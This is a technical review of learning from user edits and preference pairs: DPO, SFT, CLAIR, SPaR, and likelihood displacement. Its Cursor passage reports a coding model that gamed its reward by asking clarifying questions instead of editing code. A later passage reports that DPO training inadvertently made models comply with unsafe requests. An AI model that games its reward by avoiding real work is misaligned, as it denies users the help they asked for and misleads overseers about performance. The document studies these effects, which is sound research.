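The guarantee depends heavily on $\gamma$. Users might well arrive at the best response when it is a single word, but the chance that anyone produces one exact wording of a 300-word email is close to zero, so the lemma ensures almost no progress in that case.

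### How many edits each objective needs

The table shows how many logged triples are enough for each method to come within error $\epsilon$ of the best model with probability $1 - \delta$, ignoring constants. $N$ is the number of candidate language models and $M$ the number of candidate cost models.

| Objective | Sufficient number of triples | Error that more data cannot remove |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | $\log(N/\delta)/\epsilon^2$ | up to a multiple of $(1-\gamma)D$ |
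| Preference | $C^2 \log(N/\delta)/\epsilon^2$ | none |
| Cost | $\big[\log(N/\delta) + K^2 d \log(M/\delta)\big]/\epsilon^2$ | none |

Imitation needs the fewest triples, but it may never reach the target. Even with unlimited data, SFT learns only the distribution of revisions. The contraction lemma guarantees only that this distribution lies within $(1-\gamma)D$ of the best model, where $D$ is the reference model's distance from the best model. If $D$ is 0.5, the remaining distance is at most 0.05 for thorough editors with $\gamma = 0.9$, but it can be as large as 0.45 when $\gamma = 0.1$.

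Partial edits don't limit preference learning in this way. Preference learning depends instead on coverage, which is measured by the constant $C$. The log has to contain comparisons that would reveal a model's mistakes on the responses it will write after training. $C$ is large if training moves the model toward texts unlike any in the log.

The proof assumes that the two texts in each logged pair are drawn independently, one from the reference model and the other from the best model. Under the balance equation, this is true only if users ignore the draft and write their own answer. Real edits keep much of the draft, so most logged pairs contain two similar texts. The stated bound may therefore understate how many edits preference learning needs.

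The cost bound requires that the best model is not too far from the reference model, as measured by $K$, and that the cost function is simple, but it doesn't use the balance equation. The eluder dimension $d$ measures how complex the cost function is, and is roughly the number of examples needed before the costs of other responses become predictable. If users only deleted exclamation marks, a cost model would learn the rule quickly, but predicting which facts they will correct is much harder.

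All three are upper bounds, so a method may do well with far less data than its bound implies. The bounds suggest what will make each method perform worse, but they are less useful for ranking the methods.

### Experiments with simulated users

Misra and colleagues tested imitation and preference learning on summarising articles and writing emails, two tasks from Gao and colleagues. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the drafts, and Qwen3 32B simulated a user who edited them to fit hidden preferences that depended on the type of source text. For one kind of email, the user wanted something structured and to the point, with a professional greeting and closing. The simulated user was either strong, applying every preference, or weak, applying a random subset.

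For each type of user, the training log had 20,000 summaries or 10,000 emails. At test time, the trained model wrote 200 responses and a strong user edited them, even when the training edits came from a weak user. The figures below are edit distances divided by draft length, averaged over three runs. A figure can exceed 1 if the user makes more changes than the draft has words.

| Training | Summaries, strong | Summaries, weak | Emails, strong | Emails, weak |
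|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| DPO and SFT losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choice of model during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

The base model had no training and faced the same kind of user in both columns for each task, so its email scores of 0.51 and 0.49 measure the same thing, and differences of 0.02 mean little here.

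For summaries, SFT cut the cost almost in half when it learned from strong users and hardly at all when it learned from weak ones, as the theory predicts. It is less clear whether DPO handles weak edits better. Its cost of 0.83 looks lower than SFT's 0.93, but the SFT result has a standard deviation of 0.19. When Llama 3.3 70B was the test user, the two methods were practically equal at 0.78 and 0.77. DPO had a clearer advantage on emails.

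The bounds do not suggest that thorough edits could make preference learning worse, yet after DPO on the strong users' summaries the model needed more editing than before training. The models trained with DPO also tended to repeat text until they reached the limit of 1,000 tokens. For all methods, Misra and colleagues cut off responses once they began to repeat 200 consecutive characters, so the DPO scores already benefit from this correction. DPO can be unstable when the two responses in a pair are very similar. The choice of training settings may also have contributed, because they were chosen to give held-out revisions the highest probability, which is the SFT objective and may not select the best DPO model.

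### Combining the objectives

The largest gains came from training on both losses at once:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)$$

On summaries, the combined loss reduced the cost to 0.21 with strong users' edits and 0.36 with weak users' edits, far below the cost with either loss alone. This is plausibly because DPO only widens the gap between the two responses, while the SFT term also keeps the revision probable. Similarly, *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (Berger, Exel and colleagues, 2024) used human corrections of machine translations as preference pairs and got its best results when the model was first fine-tuned on the corrected versions.

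The combination didn't help with emails. With strong users' edits it matched DPO, and with weak users' edits it was no better than the base model. Misra and colleagues suspect they chose $\lambda$ poorly. Some summaries also followed the wrong preference. One user who wanted a teasing post with emojis got a list of questions and answers, and another who wanted questions and answers got plain prose.

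A developer can also keep the SFT, DPO and combined models and choose among them during use. For each request, the system picks the model with the lowest average editing cost so far, after subtracting a bonus for models it has rarely tried. Misra and colleagues recommend this because users at test time may differ from those in the log. In the table, the average editing cost of switching was never more than about 0.08 above that of the best method, while the combined model's was 0.15 above on emails with weak users' edits. But the two are practically equal, at 0.16, on the worst-case gap that Misra and colleagues also report for each method, so the evidence for switching is mixed. Switching also requires sending some requests to the worse models to find out which they are.

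No human editors took part in any of these experiments. Gao and colleagues had run a small check with three people, but told them which preferences to apply. The check shows that people can follow a list of preferences by hand, but it provides little evidence of how they edit when they want to use the result.

### Training directly on the cost

Misra and colleagues never ran the reinforcement learning method, because it was too difficult to implement. The closest use of edit distance as a reward replaces the user with a known correct answer. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), the reward for a response is

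$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{D_{\text{char}}}{L}\right)$$

where $D_{\text{char}}$ is the character-level edit distance to the target and $L$ is the length of the longer text. Its purpose is to give partial credit to a model that would almost never produce the target by chance. A logged revision could serve as such a target, and the developer would not need a cost model. However, the iron sentence would get a reward of 0.88 when the target is the aluminium sentence, and a correct answer in different words could score much lower.

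*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its coding model on users' reactions and releases a new version as often as every five hours. The rewards are broader than an edit distance, but one outcome Cursor tracks, whether the model's changes stay in the user's code, is similar. In a comparison on live traffic, the changes persisted 2.28 per cent more often after this training, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

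The model also learned to avoid penalties by asking clarifying questions instead of making risky changes, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The share of responses in which it edited code fell steeply until the developers noticed and changed the reward. An edit cost has the same weakness if a question counts as a draft that needed no editing.

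## Pairs that differ as little as possible

*SPaR* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) argues for making preference pairs by revising a failed response instead of sampling another one independently. In its example, a model asked twice for a story that ends with the sentence "The devil is in the details" might retell *Little Red Riding Hood* the first time and *Hansel and Gretel* the second. If only the first story has the required ending, a judge will pick it. But the stories also differ in plot, characters and wording, and the label doesn't show that only the last sentence mattered. An editor can add the missing sentence to the failed story and leave the rest unchanged.

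The result is a minimal contrast, a pair whose responses differ only in ways that affect quality. The fewer irrelevant differences a pair has, the less likely the model is to learn the wrong reason for the preference.

### What the loss does with a difference

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive what DPO would learn from a dataset if training ran all the way to the minimum of the loss. Suppose that, for a given prompt, chosen responses come from a distribution $\pi_c$ and rejected responses independently from $\pi_r$. If two responses $a$ and $b$ turn up as a pair, the odds that $a$ is the chosen one are

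$$\frac{\pi_c(a)\,\pi_r(b)}{\pi_c(b)\,\pi_r(a)}$$

The DPO loss is lowest when $\beta g_\theta(a) - \beta g_\theta(b)$ equals the logarithm of these odds. Solving for the model gives

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_c(y \mid x)}{\pi_r(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the formula multiplies a response's probability by $2^{10} = 1024$, before rescaling, if the response is twice as common among the chosen as among the rejected. Real training changes probabilities far less, but in the same direction. The reason the response is more common doesn't affect the result, so if chosen responses happen to open with "Certainly!" more often than rejected ones, the loss rewards that opening.

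Some irrelevant differences average out over many pairs. A judge who cares only about the last sentence will pick *Little Red Riding Hood* about as often as *Hansel and Gretel*, so with enough pairs the ratio of chosen to rejected stories approaches 1 for each plot. In a small dataset, chance imbalances remain, and the model may learn them. More data doesn't help when the same irrelevant difference always separates the chosen response from the rejected one.

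Cheng and colleagues tested both situations with artificial data. In one task, the model had to write a letter a given number of times, such as twelve a's, in upper or lower case. The rejected response was always in lowercase. The model learned to count better when the correct response was also in lowercase, but when it was in uppercase, the model quickly learned to write capitals and counted less well. In the other task, a story had to begin and end with given sentences, and the rejected story lacked one of them. Training on pairs that told the same story twice improved the model, while training on pairs that told two different stories made it less accurate than before. The uppercase test is an extreme case, because few real preference pairs have an irrelevant feature that always separates the chosen response from the rejected one, and the story test is closer to ordinary preference data.

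### Earlier uses in text classification

The idea of editing as little as possible is older than preference training. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) worried that classifiers of film reviews learn accidental patterns, such as a link between a genre and bad reviews. They paid crowd workers to turn negative reviews into positive ones and vice versa, and told them to make no unnecessary changes. One worker changed "worst" to "wildest" and three stars to eight. Both versions of a review have the same genre but opposite labels, so the genre can't predict the label within a pair.

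A small neural network trained on the original reviews correctly classified 79.3 per cent of the original test reviews but only 55.7 per cent of the revised ones, where guessing would get about half right. After training on both kinds, it scored 81.7 per cent on the original test reviews and 92.0 per cent on the revised ones.

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) uses small edits for testing rather than training. Experts edit a test example slightly, usually so that the right answer changes. For instance, a caption that correctly describes two chow dogs becomes false when "two" is changed to "three". A model passes a contrast set only if it gets every version right. Across ten datasets, performance was up to 25 per cent lower than on the original tests. Gardner and colleagues chose not to supply such sets for training, because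 models might find new shortcuts in them.

### CLAIR and its three comparison datasets

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues used minimal edits to create preference pairs, in a method called Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR). Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote a draft for each of 32,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, and GPT-4-turbo revised it. GPT-4-turbo was instructed to act as a teacher and minimally improve a student's answer, making it clearer, more correct and more engaging while copying every part that needed no correction. In one example, the revision follows the draft's outline and corrects a count of Parisian restaurants from two to three. The researchers discarded revisions that changed the length too much, mostly cases in which GPT-4-turbo had misinterpreted its instructions, and kept 29,000 pairs.

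They built three other datasets from the same prompts:

- On-policy choice pairs: Llama answered twice, and GPT-4-turbo picked the clearer, more correct and more engaging answer.
- Off-policy choice pairs: both answers and the judgment came from UltraFeedback. About 80 per cent of the chosen answers were by models weaker than Llama 3 8B.
- Fresh stronger answers: Llama's draft was the rejected response, and the chosen response was GPT-4-turbo's own answer, written without the draft.

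They then trained Llama on each dataset with five losses, including SFT on the chosen responses, DPO and two losses of their own. Each run made 18 passes over the data and saved a checkpoint after each pass. The main test was MixEval-Hard, a set of 988 difficult questions with known answers. Llama scored 41.45 on it before this training, about 17 points below GPT-4-turbo. The last column below shows the gain for each dataset with its best loss and checkpoint.

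| Dataset | Jaccard similarity (%) | Edit distance (characters) | Best gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | 43.11 | 1108 | 7.65 |
| On-policy choice pairs | 39.06 | 1258 | 4.65 |
| Off-policy choice pairs | 18.05 | 1203 | 2.70 |
| Fresh stronger answers | 24.35 | 1607 | 2.45 |

The CLAIR model closed 45 per cent of the gap to GPT-4-turbo. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues conclude that contrast is a major cause of the improvement.

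### How far the comparison supports the conclusion

The differences within CLAIR pairs aren't very small. A draft and its revision share 43 per cent of their distinct tokens, while the two versions in the crust example share 82 per cent of their words. The edit distance between draft and revision is only 12 per cent lower than between two separate answers by Llama. The pairs may contain fewer irrelevant differences than one would guess from these numbers, but the numbers alone give little reason to expect a three-point advantage over on-policy choice pairs.

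Each headline gain also uses the highest of 18 checkpoint scores on the same questions, which favours checkpoints that scored well by chance. Three points on this test is about 30 questions, and the standard deviation across checkpoints of the best CLAIR run was 2 points. The next table therefore adds averages over all 18 checkpoints and results on a second version of the test with different questions. It also includes length-corrected AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model judges open-ended answers. Each figure is again the gain in points with whichever loss did best on that measure.

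| Dataset | First version, average | Second version, best | Second version, average | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | 2.93 | 5.95 | 4.39 | 5.08 |
| On-policy choice pairs | 1.60 | 5.35 | 3.06 | 7.63 |
| Off-policy choice pairs | 0.64 | 4.80 | 3.52 | 2.94 |
| Fresh stronger answers | 0.49 | 5.05 | 2.73 | 6.99 |

CLAIR still leads on MixEval-Hard, but by a smaller margin. Its average is 1.3 points higher than on-policy choice pairs' on both versions of the benchmark, and on the second version the best checkpoints of all four datasets are within 1.2 points of each other. The lead also depends on the loss. With plain DPO, CLAIR's best gain on the first version was 0.55, compared with 4.00 for on-policy choice pairs.

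The improvement was also uneven. More than half of the 7.65 points came from 267 trivia questions. On the exam questions of MMLU, the CLAIR model scored 39.0, down from 43.7 before this training. On DROP, which tests reasoning about numbers in a passage, the model trained with on-policy choice pairs scored 5.6 points higher than the CLAIR model.

On-policy choice pairs scored higher than CLAIR on AlpacaEval. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues give more weight to MixEval-Hard because its answers can be checked against known ones and it is cheap enough to run on every checkpoint. They also doubt that AlpacaEval's length correction works for models that almost always write long answers. That problem may well explain the high score for fresh answers, since training on them lengthened the model's responses by nearly 1,900 characters. It explains the score for on-policy choice pairs less well, because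 they lengthened responses by 386 characters, less than the 520 in the CLAIR run with the highest AlpacaEval score. GPT-4-turbo had also been told to make answers clearer and more engaging, which MixEval-Hard hardly measures because it checks responses against short known answers.

CLAIR's lead might come from better text, regardless of the contrast within each pair, because GPT-4-turbo wrote part of every chosen response in CLAIR but only judged the on-policy choice pairs. Only the dataset of fresh answers helps test this possibility. GPT-4-turbo also wrote the chosen responses in that dataset, yet on the first version of the test, every loss that compares the two responses left Llama worse than before, even at its best checkpoint. Llama gained 2.45 points by imitating the fresh answers and only 0.65 by imitating the revisions. The fresh answers did harm only when paired with Llama's drafts,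 presumably because the chosen and rejected responses then differed in almost every way that GPT-4-turbo's writing differs from Llama's.

This is good evidence that a strong model's text isn't enough. It is less clear that minimal contrast made the difference, because a revision that copies half of Llama's draft is also closer to what Llama would write by itself. However, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues report that in both datasets the chosen responses were improbable under Llama and the rejected ones probable, and that these probabilities changed similarly during training. The comparison also can't explain CLAIR's lead over on-policy choice pairs, since those differ from CLAIR both in contrast and in which model wrote the chosen text. Separating these two factors would require an editor no stronger than the model that wrote the drafts.

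### An editor that starts from the same model

SPaR comes close to producing pairs that differ as little as possible. Cheng and colleagues start an actor, which answers prompts, and a refiner, which judges and corrects the answers, from the same base model. Each prompt has several requirements, and the refiner corrects only answers that fail at least one. Because a single correction often fails, the refiner generates several revisions, judges each one, and revises them again until one passes. The failed answer and the successful revision then form a pair for DPO.

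After three rounds with Llama 3 8B, the average score on IFEval, a test of requirements that code can check, rose from 77.9 to 81.8. When Cheng and colleagues removed the refined pairs, IFEval scores fell by 1.6 to 2.6 points, depending on the measure, and scores on FollowBench, which has more subjective requirements, fell by 3.1. A stronger model could still explain part of the gain, because both the actor and the refiner had first trained on such a model's examples. The refined pairs were only slightly more alike than separately sampled ones, with a text similarity of 0.90 compared with 0.85. As with CLAIR, a modest change in similarity went with a clear gain, which suggests that the kind of differences left in a pair matters more than the number.

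Pan and colleagues argue instead that greater contrast helps mainly because the chosen responses in such pairs tend to be better. In their experiments, varying the quality of the rejected responses while keeping the chosen ones fixed hardly changed DPO's results. Improving the chosen responses consistently helped, even when the quality gap stayed the same. A possible reason is that, in their formula, $\pi_r$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel when the rejected responses come from the reference model and $\beta = 1$, which leaves $\pi_{\text{DPO}} = \pi_c$. Training on edited pairs would then have the same target as SFT, the distribution of revisions, so the model could be no better than its editor.

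This would explain CLAIR's lead over on-policy choice pairs at least as well as contrast does, but it doesn't explain why GPT-4-turbo's fresh answers did so badly as chosen responses even though they were the better text to imitate. The chosen response probably has to be good, and most of its differences from the rejected one probably have to be relevant.

### Features that no editor changed

Minimal edits have a drawback, which Joshi and He (2021) analyze for text classification in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. Their main task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. For example, if a lady is standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza, it follows that the two children are eating something. A worker asked to make the conclusion false might change "eating" to "drinking". The two versions differ only in the verb,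 so a model that learns from them attends to verbs. It may then miss that changing "two children" to "three children" would also make the conclusion false.

They prove a version of this for a linear classifier. Each example has some features that really bear on the label and some that are only correlated with it in the training data. The vector $\mu_r$, of length 1, describes how strongly each relevant feature points to the label, and $\mu_{r1}$ is the part that belongs to the features editors change. A relevant feature that nobody edits has the same value in both versions while the label flips, so it looks as uninformative as the accidental ones. If the accidental features are as strong as the relevant ones in the training data, the edited data gives a larger error than no edited data at all whenever

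$$\|\mu_{r1}\|^2 < \frac{1 + \sqrt{13}}{6} \approx 0.767$$

Editors would have to cover about three quarters of the relevant signal just to break even.

Real edits behaved similarly. Joshi and He trained RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on 1,400 examples in which every edit inserted words. It scored 79.3 per cent on new insertion edits, while a model trained on the same number of ordinary examples scored 74.9. But when the test edits added or removed a negation, the model trained on insertions scored 55.0 per cent and the other scored 69.3. Mixing more types of edit into a training set of the same size improved accuracy on a different dataset. Collecting more edits of the usual kind helped less, and above roughly 2,000 examples ordinary data did better.

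The edits even strengthened one accidental pattern they were supposed to remove. Words such as "not" were already most common in contradictions, and the workers' edits increased this imbalance. As a result, models trained on the edits did worse on examples where a negation did not signal a contradiction. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, likewise found no advantage over an equal amount of ordinary data, and noticed that the edits helped more when they added a wider variety of phrases.

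The objection also applies to preference pairs, but probably in a weaker form. If every editor corrects facts and nobody changes the tone, the pairs contain no information about tone. A classifier trained on such edits learns to ignore tone, because the same tone appears under both labels. In DPO, however, the words that the draft and revision share cancel out of the loss, so the model's handling of tone mostly stays as it was. Choice pairs are messier, but they could have improved it.

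### Replies and newer methods

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, showed that replacing the edited words with noise hurts a classifier more than replacing other words, which is evidence that the edited words carry the signal. Joshi and He don't dispute this, but they object that the edits cover too little. They propose having a model generate edits in many different parts of a text, with people supplying only the labels.

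Another answer is to allow larger edits. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) describes machine-made rewrites of film reviews that change more of the text but still flip the sentiment. Classifiers trained on these rewrites did better than those trained on crowd workers' minimal edits in most tests on other kinds of text, but worse on tests written in the same way as the workers' edits. The number of edited reviews also matters. In *CREST* (2023), generated edits equal in number to 4 per cent of the original reviews improved accuracy on every test set, but accuracy on text from other sources began to fall when the proportion reached 85 per cent.

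An easy way to vary preference pairs is to give one chosen response several rejected versions. *PORT* (2024) creates rejected versions by introducing small errors into correct solutions to mathematics problems, changing digits in them. With three corrupted versions of each solution, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, reached 59.29 per cent, a relative gain of 8.5 per cent over the base model. Adding wrong answers from other sources seemed to help on other tasks.

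*Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method called BMC. Because the two responses in a typical preference pair are only weakly related, BMC builds a new chosen response by making minimal, targeted edits to the rejected one.

Some developers now use CLAIR in production, though not always for its contrast. *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes preference data covering about 700,000 conversations, in which the developers used CLAIR to refine the chosen responses to instruction-following prompts. If the rejected response is still a separate sample, this improves the chosen response without making the pair a minimal contrast. That would fit Pan and colleagues' explanation better than the original one. The report includes no separate test of this step.

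The most direct recent test of revised pairs is less favourable. In *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) retrained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with several published methods, including one in which a stronger teacher model corrects a student's answers. Another method samples answers separately and pairs one that passes a check with one that fails. Averaged over four benchmarks, models trained on the corrected pairs scored 0.8 to 3.0 points higher than models trained on the sampled pairs in three of four comparisons, and 0.6 points lower in the fourth. But AutoIF, which also samples answers separately and checks them with code, beat the corrected pairs all four times. The methods differ in their prompts as well as their pairs, so these results don't isolate the effect of editing.

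SPaR did worse. It raised Qwen's accuracy on IFBench, which tests requirements that code can check, from 26.5 to 33.7 per cent, but lowered its accuracy on FollowBench from 50.9 to 29.6 per cent. Cheng and colleagues had reported gains on FollowBench with other models, so the problem may lie in this run. Joshi and He's argument would also lead us to expect a model to improve on some kinds of requirement and forget others, which Li and colleagues blame on a lack of diversity in existing preference data.

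Their alternative is to make the small change in the prompt. They alter one requirement at a time, so that the new prompt allows all, some or none of the answers the old one allowed. For example, they might raise a limit of 100 words to 200. They sample answers that satisfy one prompt or both, check each requirement with its own piece of code, and pair an answer that satisfies a prompt with one that doesn't. With DPO this gave averages of 60.9 to 65.2 per cent across the two models, compared with 55.5 and 60.7 for AutoIF. Part of that lead comes from training on prompts of the same kind as the test, but FollowBench scores also rose by 3.6 to 6.6 points over the untrained models.

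## Why standard losses can fail on nearly identical pairs

The crust example is an easy case for the DPO loss because the edit changes only the last word. The shared words before it cancel, and training moves probability from "iron" to "aluminium". Most edits come earlier in a response, and the shared words after them can lower the revision's probability.

### What cancels and what doesn't

Suppose both crust sentences continue with the same clause, "which together make up most of its mass". Let $m$ be the position of the changed word, and let $\ell_t(y)$ be the log-ratio of the $t$-th token, so that the $\ell_t$ add up to $g_\theta(y)$. The quantity inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss, which we can call the margin, is then

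$$\beta\, g_\theta(y_c) - \beta\, g_\theta(y_r) = \beta \sum_{t \ge m} \big[\ell_t(y_c) - \ell_t(y_r)\big]$$

The sum starts at $m$ because the earlier terms cancel exactly. Before the change, both responses have the same words in the same contexts, so the model gives them the same probabilities. After the change, the words match again, but their contexts differ. The model may give "which" a probability of 0.9 after "aluminium" and 0.8 after "iron", so these terms remain in the loss.

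Training can therefore increase the margin by making the shared clause less probable after "iron". But the model uses the same parameters for both contexts, which are almost identical, so the clause may become less probable after "aluminium" too. The shared opening can also become less probable, because its probability cancels out of the loss and is left unconstrained.

The loss can fall even when the correct answer becomes less likely. In the short version of the example, aluminium, the correct answer, starts at a probability of 0.3 and iron at 0.6. Swapping the two probabilities reduced the loss to about 0.626. If aluminium instead falls to a hundredth of its original probability and iron to a millionth, the loss is even lower, about 0.335, although the model now almost never writes aluminium.

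### When the chosen response becomes less probable

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, work out when a training step has this effect. Let $v_c$ be the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability, a list of numbers that gives its sensitivity to each parameter of the model. Let $v_r$ be the same for the rejected response. One step of DPO changes the parameters by

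$$\Delta\theta = C\,(v_c - v_r)$$

where $C$ is a positive number that combines the step size, $\beta$ and the weight of the pair. For a small step, the change in a log-probability is roughly the inner product of its gradient with $\Delta\theta$:

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) \approx C\,\big(\|v_c\|^2 - \langle v_c, v_r\rangle\big)$$

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) \approx C\,\big(\langle v_c, v_r\rangle - \|v_r\|^2\big)$$

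The chosen response gains $\|v_c\|^2$ from the part of the update that favors it and loses $\langle v_c, v_r\rangle$ from the part that penalizes the rejected response. It becomes less probable if the inner product is larger than $\|v_c\|^2$. Yuan and colleagues call this dependence gradient entanglement.

Suppose the chosen gradient has squared length 1.0, the rejected gradient has squared length 2.0, and their inner product is 1.2. With $C = 1$, the chosen log-probability changes by $1.0 - 1.2 = -0.2$ and the rejected one by $1.2 - 2.0 = -0.8$. The gap between them grows by 0.6, so the loss decreases even though both responses become less probable.

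The chosen response becomes less probable only if the rejected gradient is longer than the chosen one, because the inner product of two gradients can't exceed the product of their lengths. High similarity alone is therefore not enough. If the chosen gradient is much longer, both responses can become more probable. Yuan and colleagues report that the rejected gradient was often longer in their experiments.

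In a simplified model, the shared words after a correction can lower the chosen response's log-probability. The model's parameters are the scores for candidate words at each position, and both responses are assumed to share them. If iron has probability 0.6 at the changed word, aluminium 0.3 and calcium 0.1, the inner product is −0.44. 
Raising aluminium and lowering iron therefore reinforce each other, and aluminium's log-probability rises by 1.30 (again with $C = 1$). If the next shared word has probability 0.9 after aluminium and 0.8 after iron, with only one alternative word, its log-probability falls by 0.02 in the chosen response and by 0.04 in the rejected one. About 65 such words would cancel the gain from the correction.

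Yuan and colleagues prove the general version of this under the assumption that the shared words are more probable after the chosen word than after the rejected one. This assumption is doubtful for edits to a model's own writing, since the model originally generated those words after "iron". If we swap the 0.9 and the 0.8, the shared word becomes more probable in both responses. The problem may appear later in training, once training has made the rest of the draft less probable after the error.

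They also tested the effect of shared words by training GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, to label the sentiment of tweets. When the responses were just "Positive" and "Negative", the chosen one became more probable. When both continued with "sentiment", the chosen response became less probable, and its probability fell further when they continued with "sentiment based on my judgement". As predicted, the word-level gradients opposed each other at "positive" and "negative" and were closely aligned at the shared words. However, the probability of the chosen response fell even though the measured inner product was below the threshold. The formula describes one very small step, so it explains the mechanism better than it predicts the outcome of a whole training run.

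### Where the lost probability goes

If both responses become less probable, other responses must become more probable. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the fall in the chosen response's probability "likelihood displacement". The displacement is benign if the probability moves to equally good answers, such as the same correction in other words, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

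Training a model to prefer one answer to another can make the preferred answer less likely. One experiment tested this with one-word answers to a single prompt, which asked the model whether it agreed with a statement. Training OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. Training Llama 3 8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" lowered the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39, and the words that gained most included "No" and "Never".

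No shared words follow the change here, so the cause must be different. A language model summarises the text so far as a list of numbers, called the hidden embedding, and scores each possible next word by the inner product of this embedding with the word's own list of numbers. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the list for "No" minus the list for "Never". Both words express negation, so the subtraction removes much of what their lists have in common, and the result can point towards "Yes". The simplified model above does not show this effect because it has no hidden embedding that can move.

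The same thing happened with whole responses. Razin and colleagues tried to make instruction-tuned Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B refuse unsafe requests more often. They sampled two responses to each request and preferred refusals to other answers, using a reward model to choose when both responses were refusals or neither was. For more than 70 per cent of the requests, both were refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma and from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama, with similar drops on test requests. The models had learned to prefer one refusal to another, and the lost probability went to answers that complied.

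These were choice pairs, but an editor who polishes the wording of a refusal also creates a pair of two refusals.

If the chosen response's probability falls, nothing in the DPO loss restores it. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) shows that the loss can approach its minimum whenever the rejected responses approach zero probability, even if the chosen ones are almost at zero too. A larger $\beta$ doesn't change where training ends up. In the proof, each response has its own parameter, so the result doesn't cover the overlap between a draft and its revision. But it does apply when preferences always go one way, as they do when the revision is automatically labeled as preferred.

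### A score for risky pairs

To find the pairs that cause displacement, Razin and colleagues derived the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES). Let $S_c$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings the model computes while reading the chosen response, one per token, and $S_r$ the same sum for the rejected response. Then

$$\text{CHES} = \langle S_c, S_r\rangle - \|S_c\|^2$$

This score has the same form as the condition for gradient entanglement, and a higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. Computing it takes one pass of the model over the data and no training.

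They ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking, and trained OLMo 1B, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B on each group separately. The higher a group's score, the more the probability of its chosen responses fell, while in low-scoring groups it rose. Ranking by edit distance did not predict these drops, although Pal and colleagues (2024) had suggested small edit distances as a cause. In nearly all of the groups selected by edit distance, the probability of the chosen responses rose.

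This is good evidence that similar wording alone doesn't cause displacement in ordinary preference data. It is weaker evidence about edited pairs, because separately written answers rarely differ by only a word or two.

For edited pairs, the score can be written as $\langle S_c, S_r - S_c\rangle$, which is close to zero if the edit barely changes the sum of the embeddings. Deleting a passage from the draft leaves the rejected response with extra embeddings. This raises the score, because more than 99 per cent of the inner products between embeddings were positive for Llama 3 8B. Adding a passage lowers the score, so revisions that shorten the draft should carry more risk than revisions that lengthen it. Razin and colleagues saw this pattern in their data, where the pairs with high scores often had a longer rejected response.

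The refusal experiment adjusted CHES for length and kept only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest scores. This prevented the drop in refusals. Adding an SFT term to the loss and keeping all the data also prevented it, but filtering raised refusal rates more. Keeping up to 15 per cent of the pairs worked about as well, but refusal rates fell when more were kept. Filtering therefore requires discarding at least 85 per cent of the pairs, which a developer with a few thousand human edits may not be able to do.

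Razin and colleagues conclude that preference data should contain sufficiently distinct responses, which seems to contradict the recommendation to use minimal contrasts. The two recommendations are compatible if a small edit makes a large difference to the model's internal representation, for example by turning a refusal into an acceptance. They conflict for small corrections inside long answers, and one way to deal with this is to change the loss.

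### Losses that specify a direction

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues argue that a loss should specify whether the chosen response becomes more or less probable, and that the right direction depends on whether it is better than what the model already writes. Their anchored preference optimization (APO) includes a loss for each case. With $r_c = \beta g_\theta(y_c)$ and $r_r = \beta g_\theta(y_r)$, the two losses for a single pair are

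$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\sigma(r_c) + \sigma(r_r)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-down}} = \sigma(r_c) - \sigma(r_c - r_r)$$

APO-zero raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. It suits pairs made by a stronger editor, whose revisions are better than the model's usual answers. APO-down lowers the probability of both responses, and lowers the rejected one's further. It suits a strong model trained on pairs from weaker models, where the comparison is informative but even the chosen response is a bad example to imitate.

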